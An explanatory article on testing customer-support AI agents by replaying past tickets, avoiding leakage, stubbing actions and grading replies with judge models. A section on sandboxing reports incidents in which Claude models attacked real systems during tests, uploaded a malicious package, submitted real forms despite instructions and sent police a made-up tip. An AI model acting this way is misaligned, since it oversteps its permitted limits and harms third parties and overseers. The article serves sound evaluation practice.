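# Testing a customer-support AI on past tickets and routing its replies by confidence

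## What a support agent does and what must be known before it answers alone

A customer-support AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to answer a company's customers, usually by chat or email. It can look up a customer's account and, where the company allows it, make changes such as issuing a refund. Earlier support chatbots followed scripts. An agent chooses its own next step, which lets it handle requests that nobody scripted but also makes it impossible to list in advance everything it might write. Companies that want an agent to answer without supervision first run it on past requests to see what it would have answered. They also give each new reply a confidence score, which they use to decide whether to send the reply directly or have a person review it first.

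Both methods work on tickets. A ticket is the record of one customer's request and every message and action that followed. Support workers receive, answer and close requests in software called a help desk, which stores the tickets.

### A damaged parcel

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks for the money back.

The agent has to work out what sort of request this is, which is sometimes hard. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had language models work as support staff in a simulated computer-parts shop. One task was to find tickets under "other" that belonged under "returns". GPT-5 retrieved a message from a parent whose son had bought something with the parent's card. The parent wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. A refund on goods that have arrived is a return, not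 a cancellation, but the model left the ticket under "other". The best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of the 150 tasks in that shop. Much stronger models have come out since, so that figure is out of date, but the error still shows that a model can misclassify a request even when it has every fact it needs.

Next the agent gathers material. *Customer support chatbot*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for language-model applications, includes a sample record for an invented company. In it, the agent retrieves three similar resolved tickets and two help articles, fetches the customer's account details and writes a reply, all in 3.1 seconds. For the lamp, the useful material would be the returns policy, the order, its price and the delivery date.

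A support agent can call tools, which are functions in the company's own software. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Nubank, a digital bank, that handles "where is my card?" requests with three tools. One fetches the customer's profile, one checks the delivery status, and one orders a replacement card. The agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it finishes, fails or needs to ask the customer something. It follows a written routine that the bank adapted from its support workers' procedures.

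Ordering a new card differs from the other two calls because it changes something, as a refund does. Models sometimes retry a call after a glitch, so Gupta and colleagues require actions to be safe to repeat. Otherwise the lamp's owner might be refunded twice. They also let the agent confirm an outcome only after the tool returns a success message.

Finally, the agent writes a reply such as "I'm sorry about the lamp. I've refunded the full price, and you'll see it on your card within five days." This reply is correct only if the policy covers breakage in transit, the refund went through for the right order and amount, and the money will reach the card within five days. Any of these can be false even when the reply reads well.

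### Sent, drafted or handed over

The agent can handle a ticket in three ways. It can send its reply straight to the customer, hold the reply as a draft for a support worker to approve, edit or discard, or pass the whole ticket to a support worker, which is called a handover (many companies say "escalation"). A complaint about a cracked lamp could go any of these ways. The agent might send its reply if the lamp is cheap and the customer includes a clear photo of the crack, but hold a draft if the lamp is expensive and there is no photo. If the customer threatens to sue, it might hand over the ticket.

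At Nubank, the agent hands over to a person when a situation falls outside its routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence in the proposed reply is low. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* lists what should be passed on with the ticket, including the transcript, account history, actions already taken and the reason for the handover. Without these, the customer has to start again, and a support worker who cannot see that the agent already issued a refund may issue another.

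A company is responsible for the replies its AI sends, which is an obvious reason not to send them all. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling binds no other court and the sum is small, but a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks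 the same question. Air Canada could have checked this answer against the policy on its own website.

### How far companies let agents go

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of practice, though it covers all industries, not just support. It draws on 306 survey responses from people who build agents and 20 detailed interviews, but its main findings rest on the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot, and each question drew fewer answers than that. Of 60 such systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 whose builders reported how they check quality, 74% relied on human judgement. External customers were the main users of only 40% of systems, and interviewed teams described starting with their own employees because mistakes there are less serious.

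Some of the interviewed teams already used a version of confidence routing. A second model scored each response, low-scoring responses went to experts, and the team spot-checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates.

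Newer figures measure different things. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey from August 2026 of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In it, 56% let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Differences in who responded may partly explain such a steep drop in one month. The question also concerned code and system changes, not replies to customers.

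Executives are pushing customer service teams to automate, but the returns have mostly fallen short. In October 2025, the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 service leaders, and 91% reported pressure from executives to adopt AI, according to IT-Online's *Customer service leaders under pressure to implement AI* (2026). Gartner asked 275 leaders about results the following summer, and Gibson's *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (2026) reports that only 4% of customer service organisations had achieved the return they expected.

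### The usual order of release

Companies that proceed carefully widen the agent's audience in stages.

| Stage | Who sees the agent's output | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Historical replay: the agent answers closed tickets and nothing goes out | The team testing it | The old customer cannot react to a new reply; policies may have changed since |
| Live shadow run: the agent answers tickets as they arrive, while support workers do the real answering | The team testing it | Customers still cannot react; no refund or other action really happens |
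| Drafts | Support workers | A hurried worker approves a wrong draft |
| Small share of traffic | A few per cent of customers | Real people bear the errors; rare errors may not show up |
| Wider release | All customers with permitted kinds of request | One misread rule repeats across thousands of tickets |

Langfuse's plan skips the live shadow run and goes from resolved tickets to drafts, then to customers once support workers are changing little in the drafts before sending them. Langfuse also suggests releasing one category at a time, so that replies to "where is my order?" might go live while replies to damage claims stay in draft. Nubank adds a stage before any customer is involved. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) test new versions of the bank's agents in conversations with language models that play customers, and only the versions that pass go on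 to a live trial.

Nubank starts new versions on 1% to 5% of traffic, which limits the damage they can do but also how much the bank can learn. If a help desk gets 10,000 tickets a week and its agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 replies, the mistake will appear about once in ten weeks at 1% of traffic.

The company also loses information when it lets the agent answer alone. While support workers edit the agent's drafts, every edit is a correction from someone who knows the job. Once replies go straight to customers, nobody corrects them, and the company has to infer from the customer's behaviour whether the agent was right.

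### What the outcome measures count

The most commercially important of these inferences is the resolution, because some vendors charge by it. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out the rules for Fin, an agent sold by the software company Intercom at $0.99 per resolution. A resolution occurs when the customer confirms that the last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more. The page is frank about the consequence: a customer who gets an answer, is frustrated and simply leaves counts as resolved, and the company pays. (If Fin detects the frustration and hands over, it does not. If the customer later reopens the conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge.)

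Deflection is a looser metric. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines it to also include customers who left before getting any answer or after reacting badly to one, so a deflection rate can rise because the agent got worse.

Self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers resolve their issue with the agent and never ask for a person. A help desk can easily see whether a customer asked for a person, but it is much harder to tell whether the issue was resolved, so the count tends to include customers who gave up. Langfuse makes the same point about handover rates, since people who give up silently never ask for a human.

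Repeat contact catches some of them, and how many depends on the window and on what counts as a repeat. Fin's reports count any new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution, so a question about a different order counts against the agent. The lamp's owner, who was told to wait five days for a refund that never came, writes back on day six, outside all three windows. A seven-day window restricted to the same issue would catch that customer, but would miss one who gave up on the shop and disputed the charge with the bank.

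Customers can also rate the chat afterwards, typically out of five, but most don't. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in which only 17% of 680,676 chats had ratings. Ratings also mix correctness with whether customers got what they wanted. A customer may give one star when the agent rightly refuses a refund, or five when it grants one against the rules.

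Transactional net promoter score (tNPS) comes from a survey straight after the contact that asks how likely the customer is to recommend the company. On the usual scale of 0 to 10, those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters and those who answer 6 or less are detractors:

tNPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

The score runs from −100 to 100, and very different mixes of customers can produce the same score. It is 20 when 60% are promoters and 40% are detractors, and also when 20% are promoters and the rest are lukewarm, although two in five customers are unhappy in the first case. A company can also raise tNPS by giving the agent less to do. Gupta and colleagues point out that handing hard cases and frustrated customers to people typically improves tNPS but lowers the self-service rate.

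In a live trial in August 2024, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 647 support workers either to supervise an AI agent or to work without one. On the simpler chats that the agent was allowed to take, customer ratings fell by 0.412 points out of five, while repeat contact within seven days did not change significantly. When the agent finished the chat alone, ratings were 0.858 points below those of similar chats with support workers, again with no detectable difference in repeat contact. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's manner, since it seemed to solve problems about as often as the workers did. They may be right, but the results could be the same if more of the agent's customers had given up on getting help.

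At Nubank, by contrast, when Alcobaça and colleagues swapped the model behind one agent, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points but tNPS showed no statistically significant change. Whether the swap counts as a big improvement or none therefore depends on the metric used.

None of these measures shows whether the reply was true. Moffatt's chat would probably have counted as a resolution, since the chatbot gave a clear answer and Moffatt acted on it before learning it was wrong.

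### Two separate questions

Outcome measures are also available only after an agent has answered customers, so a company can't use them to decide whether to let it start. For that decision, the company needs to know how often the agent would have been right on past tickets, and whether the tickets it will get wrong can be identified in advance. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

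Suppose a company gives two agents 100 tickets each, holds back the 20 replies from each agent with the lowest confidence scores, and sends the other 80. The first agent gets 95 tickets right, but its scores are unrelated to its mistakes. Holding back 20 replies removes about one of its five errors, so about four of the 80 replies sent are wrong, and the error rate is still about 5%. The second agent gets only 90 right, but nine of its ten errors are among the 20 replies held back. Only one of the 80 replies sent is wrong, an error rate of 1.25%. The less accurate agent is therefore safer to let answer alone, provided that its scores predict errors as well on new tickets as they did on old ones.

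## How a replay of past tickets is set up and what it records

To compare two agents in this way, a company needs each agent's replies to past tickets and the confidence score of each reply. It gets both from a historical replay, which vendors also call a simulation, a backtest or a batch test. Macha's *Agent Simulations* describes the whole procedure for one product that works with the help desks Zendesk and Freshdesk.

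The company picks old tickets, cuts each one off at the point where the agent would reply, and gives the agent the information that was available at that moment. It intercepts any changes the agent tries to make and records what the agent does. A mistake in these steps rarely produces an error message, but it usually makes the agent look better or worse than it is.

### Drawing the sample

Macha's users choose tickets with a search query and a date range, and they can filter out automatic replies before paying for the run. The results apply only to the kinds of tickets the query selects. Resolved tickets have an answer to compare against, but testing only on them makes the agent look better than it is, because unresolved tickets tend to be hard ones, such as a dispute that ended up with the customer's bank.

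An earlier chatbot can distort the sample in the opposite direction. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 requests a week. An old chatbot finishes 400 simple ones, and support workers get the other 600. The new agent would be right on 95% of the simple requests and 70% of the rest. A replay of the workers' tickets gives 70%, but if the agent replaces the chatbot and takes all 1,000 requests, it will get 80% right. If the chatbot stays and the agent takes only the requests it doesn't finish, 70% is the correct figure. The company therefore has to decide before it draws the sample whether the agent will replace the chatbot.

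A company that samples past tickets from an old Zendesk view (a saved list of tickets) will miss the conversations that only Zendesk's AI agents handled. Zendesk began to show these conversations as tickets in October 2025, but it also added a condition to customers' existing views that hides them.

The date range of the tickets also limits what a replay can test. Sher's *Batch test Fin AI Agent* describes how Intercom's software generates up to 50 test questions for its agent Fin from conversations in the last 30 to 90 days. A set generated in October therefore has no questions from the Christmas delivery season. My AskAI's *Test* describes a similar product that imports old tickets only when a company first signs up. Users can add newer questions themselves, but the imported sample gets older every month.

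A purely random sample may contain very few of the tickets that matter most. If 2% of tickets are damage claims, a random sample of 500 will have about ten. The company can draw 100 damage claims and 400 other tickets instead, but then it has to weight the results. Say the agent gets 20 of the damage claims wrong and 20 of the others. The raw error rate is 40 out of 500, or 8%, but the expected rate on real traffic is

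0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.3%

### Cutting the ticket

A closed ticket includes the support worker's replies, so the agent must not see all of it. Testers usually cut the ticket just before one of those replies. The ticket about the cracked lamp might contain the complaint, a worker's request for a photo, the photo, and a message confirming the refund. It would provide two tests, one cut after the complaint and one after the photo.

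In the second test, the agent takes over a conversation that someone else started. *Automate Multi-Turn Agent Testing with Conversation History in Agentforce* (Martinez, 2025) describes test cases for Salesforce's agents that include earlier turns in this way. The customer's next recorded message can't be used to continue the conversation, because the customer was replying to the worker, not the agent.

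Cutting the ticket at the worker's reply can also show the agent messages it would not have seen in live use. Customers often send several messages in a row, such as "my lamp is broken" and then the order number two minutes later. A worker who answered an hour later had both messages, but an agent that answers within seconds would have had only the first and would have needed to ask for the order number. To match live use, the company should cut the ticket at the point when the agent would have answered, which is the time of the first message plus however long the agent will be set to wait.

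Tickets also contain tags, categories and internal notes. Workers often add these when they close the ticket, and a tag like "damaged in transit, refund approved" reveals the answer. If the help desk keeps a history of these fields, the company can restore their earlier values. Otherwise it should leave them out.

A replay can also omit attachments. Intercom's batch test doesn't support image recognition, according to Sher, so it can't show how the agent would judge a photo of the crack.

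### Restoring what was knowable

Leakage occurs when information from after the cut reaches the agent. The most obvious kind happens when the agent searches for similar resolved tickets, as the agent in Langfuse's sample record did. The closest match to the lamp ticket is the lamp ticket itself, which includes the worker's reply. An agent that copies this reply will appear to do very well, but the company won't learn how it would handle a new ticket about a broken lamp.

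Even with that one ticket hidden, the agent may have access to the answer. The customer may have opened a second ticket about the same lamp, or a worker may have turned the answer into a help article. My AskAI also uses workers' replies to propose answers that fill gaps in the agent's knowledge. Once the company accepts those answers, the agent has the solutions to some of the old tickets.

Such articles will also help future customers who ask the same thing, but a replay can make it look as if every question already has an article, even questions that nobody has asked before. A simple remedy is to freeze the knowledge base on a given date and replay only tickets that arrived afterwards.

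Account data causes a different problem because Macha's replay runs read tools, such as order lookups, against live systems. Macha warns that these lookups return current data, so the agent can see a refund that the shop made after the customer's message. The agent might then tell the lamp's owner that the money is already on its way, and a reviewer would mark the reply wrong even though it matched the data the agent saw.

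Live data can also make a ticket too easy. Suppose a customer asked where a parcel was when it was five days late and the tracking page still showed "in transit". Today the same lookup returns "delivered", so the agent can easily answer a question that was difficult at the time.

The most accurate fix is to rebuild the account from dated events. If the shop shipped the lamp on 4 March, delivered it on 9 March and refunded it on 12 March, a ticket from 10 March should show the delivery but not the refund. This works only if the company's systems keep old statuses instead of overwriting them.

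Some vendors test with made-up customer data instead of live data. In Intercom's simulations, which test the written procedures that Fin follows, the tester types in the customer's data. Applied Labs' *Simulations* describes "test customers", which supply orders and subscriptions when the agent looks them up. Made-up accounts are consistent and safe, but they may be tidier than real ones. For example, a real customer may have two accounts under different email addresses, and the test will include that case only if the tester thinks of it.

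Intercom's batch test is further from real accounts because it uses sample data instead of live lookups and runs as a generic user by default. It can therefore test questions like "how do refunds work?" much better than questions like "where is my refund?"

The replay also has to set the date to that of the original ticket. Otherwise, when a year-old ticket is replayed, a lamp that broke in its first week will seem to be a year old, and the agent will refuse the return. Intercom's procedure simulations let the tester set a date and time for this sort of check.

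Policies need different treatment from account data. Suppose the lamp's owner wrote on day 20 and the worker granted a refund because the shop then accepted returns for 30 days. The shop has since cut the limit to 14 days. An agent following today's policy would refuse the refund, and the refusal would count as an error when compared with the old reply. Restoring the old policy would remove the mismatch, but it would test the agent under a rule that no longer applies.

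For a launch decision, it makes more sense to restore the account as it was, keep today's policy, and flag old replies that the policy has made outdated. But if the policy reads "from 1 May, returns within 14 days" and the simulated date is in March, the agent may correctly treat the new rule as not yet in effect. Moving all the dates in the ticket and the account forward by the same amount avoids this.

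### Stubbing the actions

A stubbed action is a tool call that the software records and answers with a made-up result, without carrying it out. In Macha's replay, tools that add replies, change a ticket's status or tag it return a plausible success message, and the agent continues as if the change had gone through. Intercom's batch test shows which task or procedure would have started but doesn't run it, so the tester can't see how the agent would have handled the later steps.

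A real refund may fail because the payment system timed out or someone had already refunded the order. If every stub reports success, every "I've refunded the full price" in the replay will look true, and an agent that announces refunds without checking the result will pass. The replay then doesn't test Nubank's rule that the agent may confirm an action only after a success message.

Intercom's data connectors link it to outside systems. It advises users to run one simulation in which a connector returns valid data and another in which it returns nothing or fails. A replay can do something similar by making some of the stubbed refunds fail.

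Stubs can also accept invalid requests. If the agent refunds $400 for a $40 lamp and the stub returns "success", only someone who reads the tool call can see the mistake. A better stub checks that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount is no more than the customer paid.

Combining live lookups with stubbed actions can give the agent contradictory results. For example, the agent issues a refund, receives a success message, then checks the order and finds no refund. It may try again, apologise to the customer for a failure or hand over the ticket, none of which would have happened with a real refund. To prevent this, the software has to record the simulated refund and include it in later lookups during the same test.

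### Keeping the agent away from real systems

Two sets of incidents at the AI company Anthropic show why it would be a mistake to write "this is a test, do not issue real refunds" in the agent's instructions, even though that would be easier.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. But the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target, so the model assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked anyway. Another, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while uploading a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen systems installed the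 package.

Anthropic believes that properly isolating the models from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. I think that applies to customer support too, so these cases are not evidence that a support agent will start hacking during a replay. But they do show that a tester can wrongly tell a model it is cut off from the world. This may even make the model less careful with refunds, because it thinks they are pretend.

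The incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026 are closer to support work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Despite instructions to stop before the final submission, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In a separate run, it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide. Its instructions for that run ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms.

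Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

A support agent could make a similar mistake without ill intent. If the stubbed refund tool crashes, the agent may look for another way to help the customer, such as emailing the payments team. The company has to block these routes through access rights. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard controls: the fewest permissions the task needs, narrowly limited credentials, and a sandbox (a closed-off environment) for running tools. A good model for a replay is the "read-first" agent described in *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), which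 can search, compare and draft but cannot write to the company's systems.

The company should list the tools that may run for real and stub everything else. If it listed the tools to block instead, a new tool for issuing store credit would run for real until someone remembered to add it. Even lookups need checking, since one that verifies a customer's identity might text them a code. Before the full replay, the company can have the agent attempt a refund on a test account, then check the payment provider's records to confirm that no refund was issued.

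A feature called a "test" isn't necessarily isolated from the live system. Zendesk warns that its button for testing an AI agent creates real tickets. Macha's "Test Run", which is separate from its simulations, takes real actions on a real ticket (Abbas, 2026, *How Do You Test an AI Agent Before It Goes Live*).

### What to save

For each test, the company should save the agent's reply, its tool calls with their results, its confidence score and its proposed route (send, draft or handover). The record for the lamp ticket might contain an order lookup, a stubbed refund of $40, the text of the reply, a score of 0.83 and the route "draft".

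Macha saves the full transcript, labels the stubbed calls and adds a grade from a judge model, which is a language model that grades replies. The results it lists don't include a confidence score. My AskAI shows whether the agent would have handed the conversation to a person and whether it had enough knowledge to answer. Companies that want to set thresholds need the score itself, because if they save only the route, they would have to rerun the whole replay to see the effect of a different threshold.

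The record also needs the versions of the model, the instructions and the knowledge base. Macha records the model and the ticket query, and suggests comparing two versions of an agent's instructions by running both on the same tickets. But its lookups are live, so a difference in the results might come from orders that changed between runs rather than from the instructions. Running both versions on the same day reduces this problem.

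Results will still vary somewhat between runs even if nothing has changed because, as Fin's makers point out, an agent can answer the same question in different ways. If it would grant a particular refund seven times out of ten, a single run records only whether it did so that time. Running some of the tickets more than once shows how much the answers vary.

The replay copies personal data from old tickets into transcripts and exported spreadsheets, including names, addresses, and sometimes card numbers or medical details. For one of its tools for training support workers, Zendesk tells users to redact sensitive data before reusing real tickets. Blanking everything out would break a replay, because the agent can't look up an order without its number. It's better to give each name and number its own substitute, use that substitute wherever the original appears, and delete the transcripts when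 the company deletes the tickets.

### What other products test

Many products with similar names don't replay tickets. Intercom is moving away from its batch test. Existing users can keep it, but Fin's documentation directs new workspaces to a tool called Evals. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* describes test conversations that include a simulated customer, data for the agent to use and criteria for a judge model. A company can generate these tests from real conversations, but each one produces a new conversation on a similar topic.

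Zendesk's *Best practices for testing AI agents* lists four places to test: a sandbox, the live system, a test widget and a simulator that generates conversations from scenarios the user writes. None of them is a replay of past tickets. Salesforce can generate test cases from a company's knowledge documents (Salesforce, 2025). These can show whether the agent uses the documents properly, but they probably won't include questions the documents don't cover. Salesforce also lets developers block a release until the agent passes its tests.

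Microsoft does use old tickets, which it calls cases, but to test how well its AI fills in case fields rather than how well it replies. Its *Run case enrichment simulation to assess AI prediction quality* describes a tool that predicts the fields of a historical case and compares them with the values on record. Microsoft's *Simulate AI field prediction capability from Case Management Agent* (2025) adds that users can upload email, chat or voice transcripts instead. Neither test would catch an agent that files the lamp under "damaged goods" but refunds the wrong amount.

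### Running on live tickets instead

Microsoft's *Use shadow mode for Case Management Agent predictions* (2026) announced that the agent can also do a live shadow run, in which it drafts replies and recommends actions on live cases without sending emails or updating records. Administrators then compare its output with what people did.

| | Historical replay | Live shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A year of tickets is available at once, but rebuilding old accounts takes work | Little to rebuild, but the company has to wait for tickets |
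| Freshness | Questions may concern old products and policies | Questions and policies are current |
| Account state | Rebuilt, made up or out of date | Correct, if the agent runs before a worker changes anything |
| Blind spots | Leaked answers; old problems that no longer occur | Rare requests; seasons outside the run |

Running the agent costs about the same with either method. Macha puts a Test Run at about $0.40 a ticket, and at that price 5,000 tickets would cost $2,000. The wait for new tickets in a shadow run is often a bigger drawback than the expense. If a help desk gets 10,000 tickets a week and one in 1,000 concerns a particular kind of fraud, a shadow run needs ten weeks to collect 100 examples. A year of old tickets would contain about 520.

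A shadow run avoids most leakage only if the agent handles each ticket soon after it arrives. If the agent processes new tickets in a nightly batch, a worker will already have refunded the lamp, and the agent's lookup will show the refund, as it would in a careless replay. The agent's actions also still need stubs, so a shadow run is no better than a replay at showing whether a particular refund would have gone through.

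A company can use the two methods to check each other. It can save the agent's output from a two-week shadow run, then replay the same tickets a few months later with the same version of the agent. If the agent does much better in the replay, the likely cause is leakage. If it does much worse, the company has probably failed to restore something the agent needs.

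## Deciding whether a replayed answer was good

Replaying 5,000 tickets produces 5,000 ungraded replies. Until the company knows which were good, it can't calculate an error rate or check whether the agent's low-confidence replies are the wrong ones. It can compare each reply with what the support worker wrote, grade it against a written rubric, or check whether the customer's account ended up in the right state. People would need weeks to read that many replies, so companies often use a judge model for the first two methods.

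### Comparing with the support worker's reply

Every resolved ticket comes with a reference reply, the one the support worker wrote. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) used these replies to grade an agent for Alibaba Cloud's technical support. The 1,883 old tickets in the test contained 3,737 points where a reply could move the ticket forward. The agent answered at each point, and a judge model compared its answer with the worker's.

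The judge calls a reply consistent if it takes the same main action as the worker's, such as asking for the same information or giving the same link. A reply that takes the right general approach but leaves out important details is partially consistent. A reply is inconsistent if it skips a question the worker needed to ask, misses the core of the solution or gets a fact wrong. The judge ignores greetings and sign-offs. It also reads a summary of the whole ticket, including the final resolution, so it can accept a solution that differs from the worker's but fits that resolution.

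Comparing the agent's reply with the worker's answer catches errors that are otherwise hard to see. One customer asked whether a signed link would open a file in private storage. The worker said yes and mentioned the traffic charges, while the agent asked for error codes that weren't needed.

Two experts labelled a sample of replies, and the judge matched their consensus more than 90% of the time. That is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues don't report the sample size or how many of the judge's errors were wrong passes and how many were wrong fails. The agreement rate also depends on how often the agent is right. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every reply will agree with the experts 95% of the time. In this study, 51% to 65% of the agent's replies were fully consistent before any refinement, depending on the product, so the judge had plenty of good and bad replies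 to tell apart.

The method fails when the worker was wrong. Suppose the worker misread the delivery date and refused to refund the cracked lamp. The judge will fail an agent that correctly grants the refund and pass one that repeats the worker's mistake. The allowance for other solutions doesn't help, because the ticket's final resolution was also a refusal.

Workers may not be wrong very often. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, examined 2,760 workers' replies about a bank's referral programme, and their manual review suggested that worker errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected. A bigger problem was that workers knew things the agent couldn't look up. An AI checker could fully verify only 74.8% of the factual claims in the replies from the agent's own sources, and only 54.8% of the replies had nothing left unverified.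 (The checker erred on the side of suspicion, and about a third of its flags were false alarms in a test on 100 examples.)

One of the unverified claims was that a status updates within 96 hours. The agent's knowledge base doesn't include this rule, so an honest agent will give no figure and fail to match the worker, even though an agent that guesses "96 hours" will match.

Liu and colleagues found that workers often gave different or even contradictory replies to similar tickets, so no agent could match them all.

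Sounding like a worker doesn't make an agent better either. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their agent to follow templates of workers' answers, and a judge preferred it to the final version in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. But in a live trial, the template version closed 78.6% of conversations without a worker, while the final version closed 84.4%. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of the template version's conversations and 0.9% of the final version's.

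### Grading against a written rubric

A rubric lists what a good reply must do, so the judge needs no reference reply. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) extracted common workflows from about 350,000 transcripts of real support conversations. They turned these into 500 test scenarios with simulated customers and mock tools. Each conversation is new, but a company could apply the same rubric to a replayed one.

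The judge first decides how the conversation ended, then scores the agent from 1 to 5 on each of following the workflow, using tools correctly, respecting limits, communicating well and being efficient. To pass, the agent needs at least 4 for workflow and for limits. It also fails if it claims an action it never performed, such as saying "I've refunded the lamp" without a successful refund call, however well the rest reads.

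The rubric counts an ending as good if the agent solved the problem, correctly explained that it was out of scope, or "appropriately transferred" it. The SkillForge judge instead marks any suggestion to contact human support as inconsistent. That makes sense at Alibaba Cloud, where a support worker already reviews every reply, but elsewhere it would penalize an agent for handing over a ticket it shouldn't answer.

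A company that wants to set confidence thresholds should count handovers separately from replies. Suppose an agent correctly hands over 30 of 100 tickets, answers 60 correctly and answers 10 incorrectly. Its pass rate is 90% if correct handovers count as passes, but 10 of the 70 replies it would have sent (14%) are wrong.

The choice of judge greatly affects the result. Laskar and colleagues had five judge models grade the same conversations with the same rubric, and the pass rate for GPT-5.4 ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%. On average, two judges gave the same verdict 84.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.524, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The study had no human labels to show which judge was most accurate.

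The judges did agree that GPT-5.4 was the best of the 17 models in the main test. Similarly, the four judges used by Stoianov and colleagues flagged between 1.5% and 9.5% of one agent's answers, but all ranked that agent above the same rival. A judge can therefore help choose between two agents even when its pass rate is a bad estimate of how often either is right.

Rubrics also miss problems they have no category for. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should have checked the cart for dairy first, but the rubric had no safety category, so the judge filed the problem under brand voice.

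In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the confirmation step, but 113 of those notes were categorized as brand-voice problems. None blocked a release, because the automatic release check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had noticed many of the problems, so better categories connected to the release check would have helped more than a smarter judge.

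Some criteria are also harder to grade than others. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the bank NatWest that sorts cases into fraud, scams and disputes. Bank experts and a judge model gave yes-or-no ratings of its conversations. They agreed 76–92% of the time on objective criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and customer frustration. The lower end of the first range is 79% in the paper's results section.

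60% agreement is very weak for a yes-or-no rating. If the experts and the judge each called 70% of conversations empathetic at random, they would agree 58% of the time.

A detailed rubric may help people agree on whether a reply was good. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), three people scored 200 complaint conversations for how fair the treatment, the procedure and the outcome were. Their scores had average rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.83, so they mostly put the conversations in a similar order. But this was agreement between people, and a judge model might do worse.

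### Checking the state of the account

When a ticket calls for an action, the company can ignore the reply's wording and check what the agent changed. In a replay, it can check what the recorded tool calls would have changed. If the lamp's owner was due $40 and the agent requested a $40 refund on the right order, the reply passes.

This check will pass a reply that refunds the correct amount but gives a false explanation. For example, the agent might write "I've refunded the lamp because the courier admitted dropping it" when the courier admitted nothing, and the customer may then repeat this to the courier. The check also can't tell whether the agent correctly answered a question like "do you ship to Norway?", because the account should stay the same whether the answer is true or false.

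An agent can reach the right final state by taking wrong steps. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of simulated airline support in which 8–17% of the calls that changed data broke policy even though the data ended up correct. For example, an agent might refund the lamp without checking the customer's identity and happen to be dealing with the real owner.

Somebody also has to decide what the right state is. Copying it from what the worker did brings back the problem of treating the worker's mistakes as correct. It also fails an agent that offers a replacement when the worker chose a different remedy, even if the shop allows both. It is better to write down every outcome the policy permits.

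Still, account checks catch errors that judges miss. Im ran agents through 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations, then used an account check to compare the final data with the correct data and had a judge model read the transcripts. The two methods agreed on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, but based on human labels for 120 conversations, it wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. The account check wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%.

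In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passed all 11. That model is small and now old, but the strongest judge Im tried still passed six. With the policy document in its instructions, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

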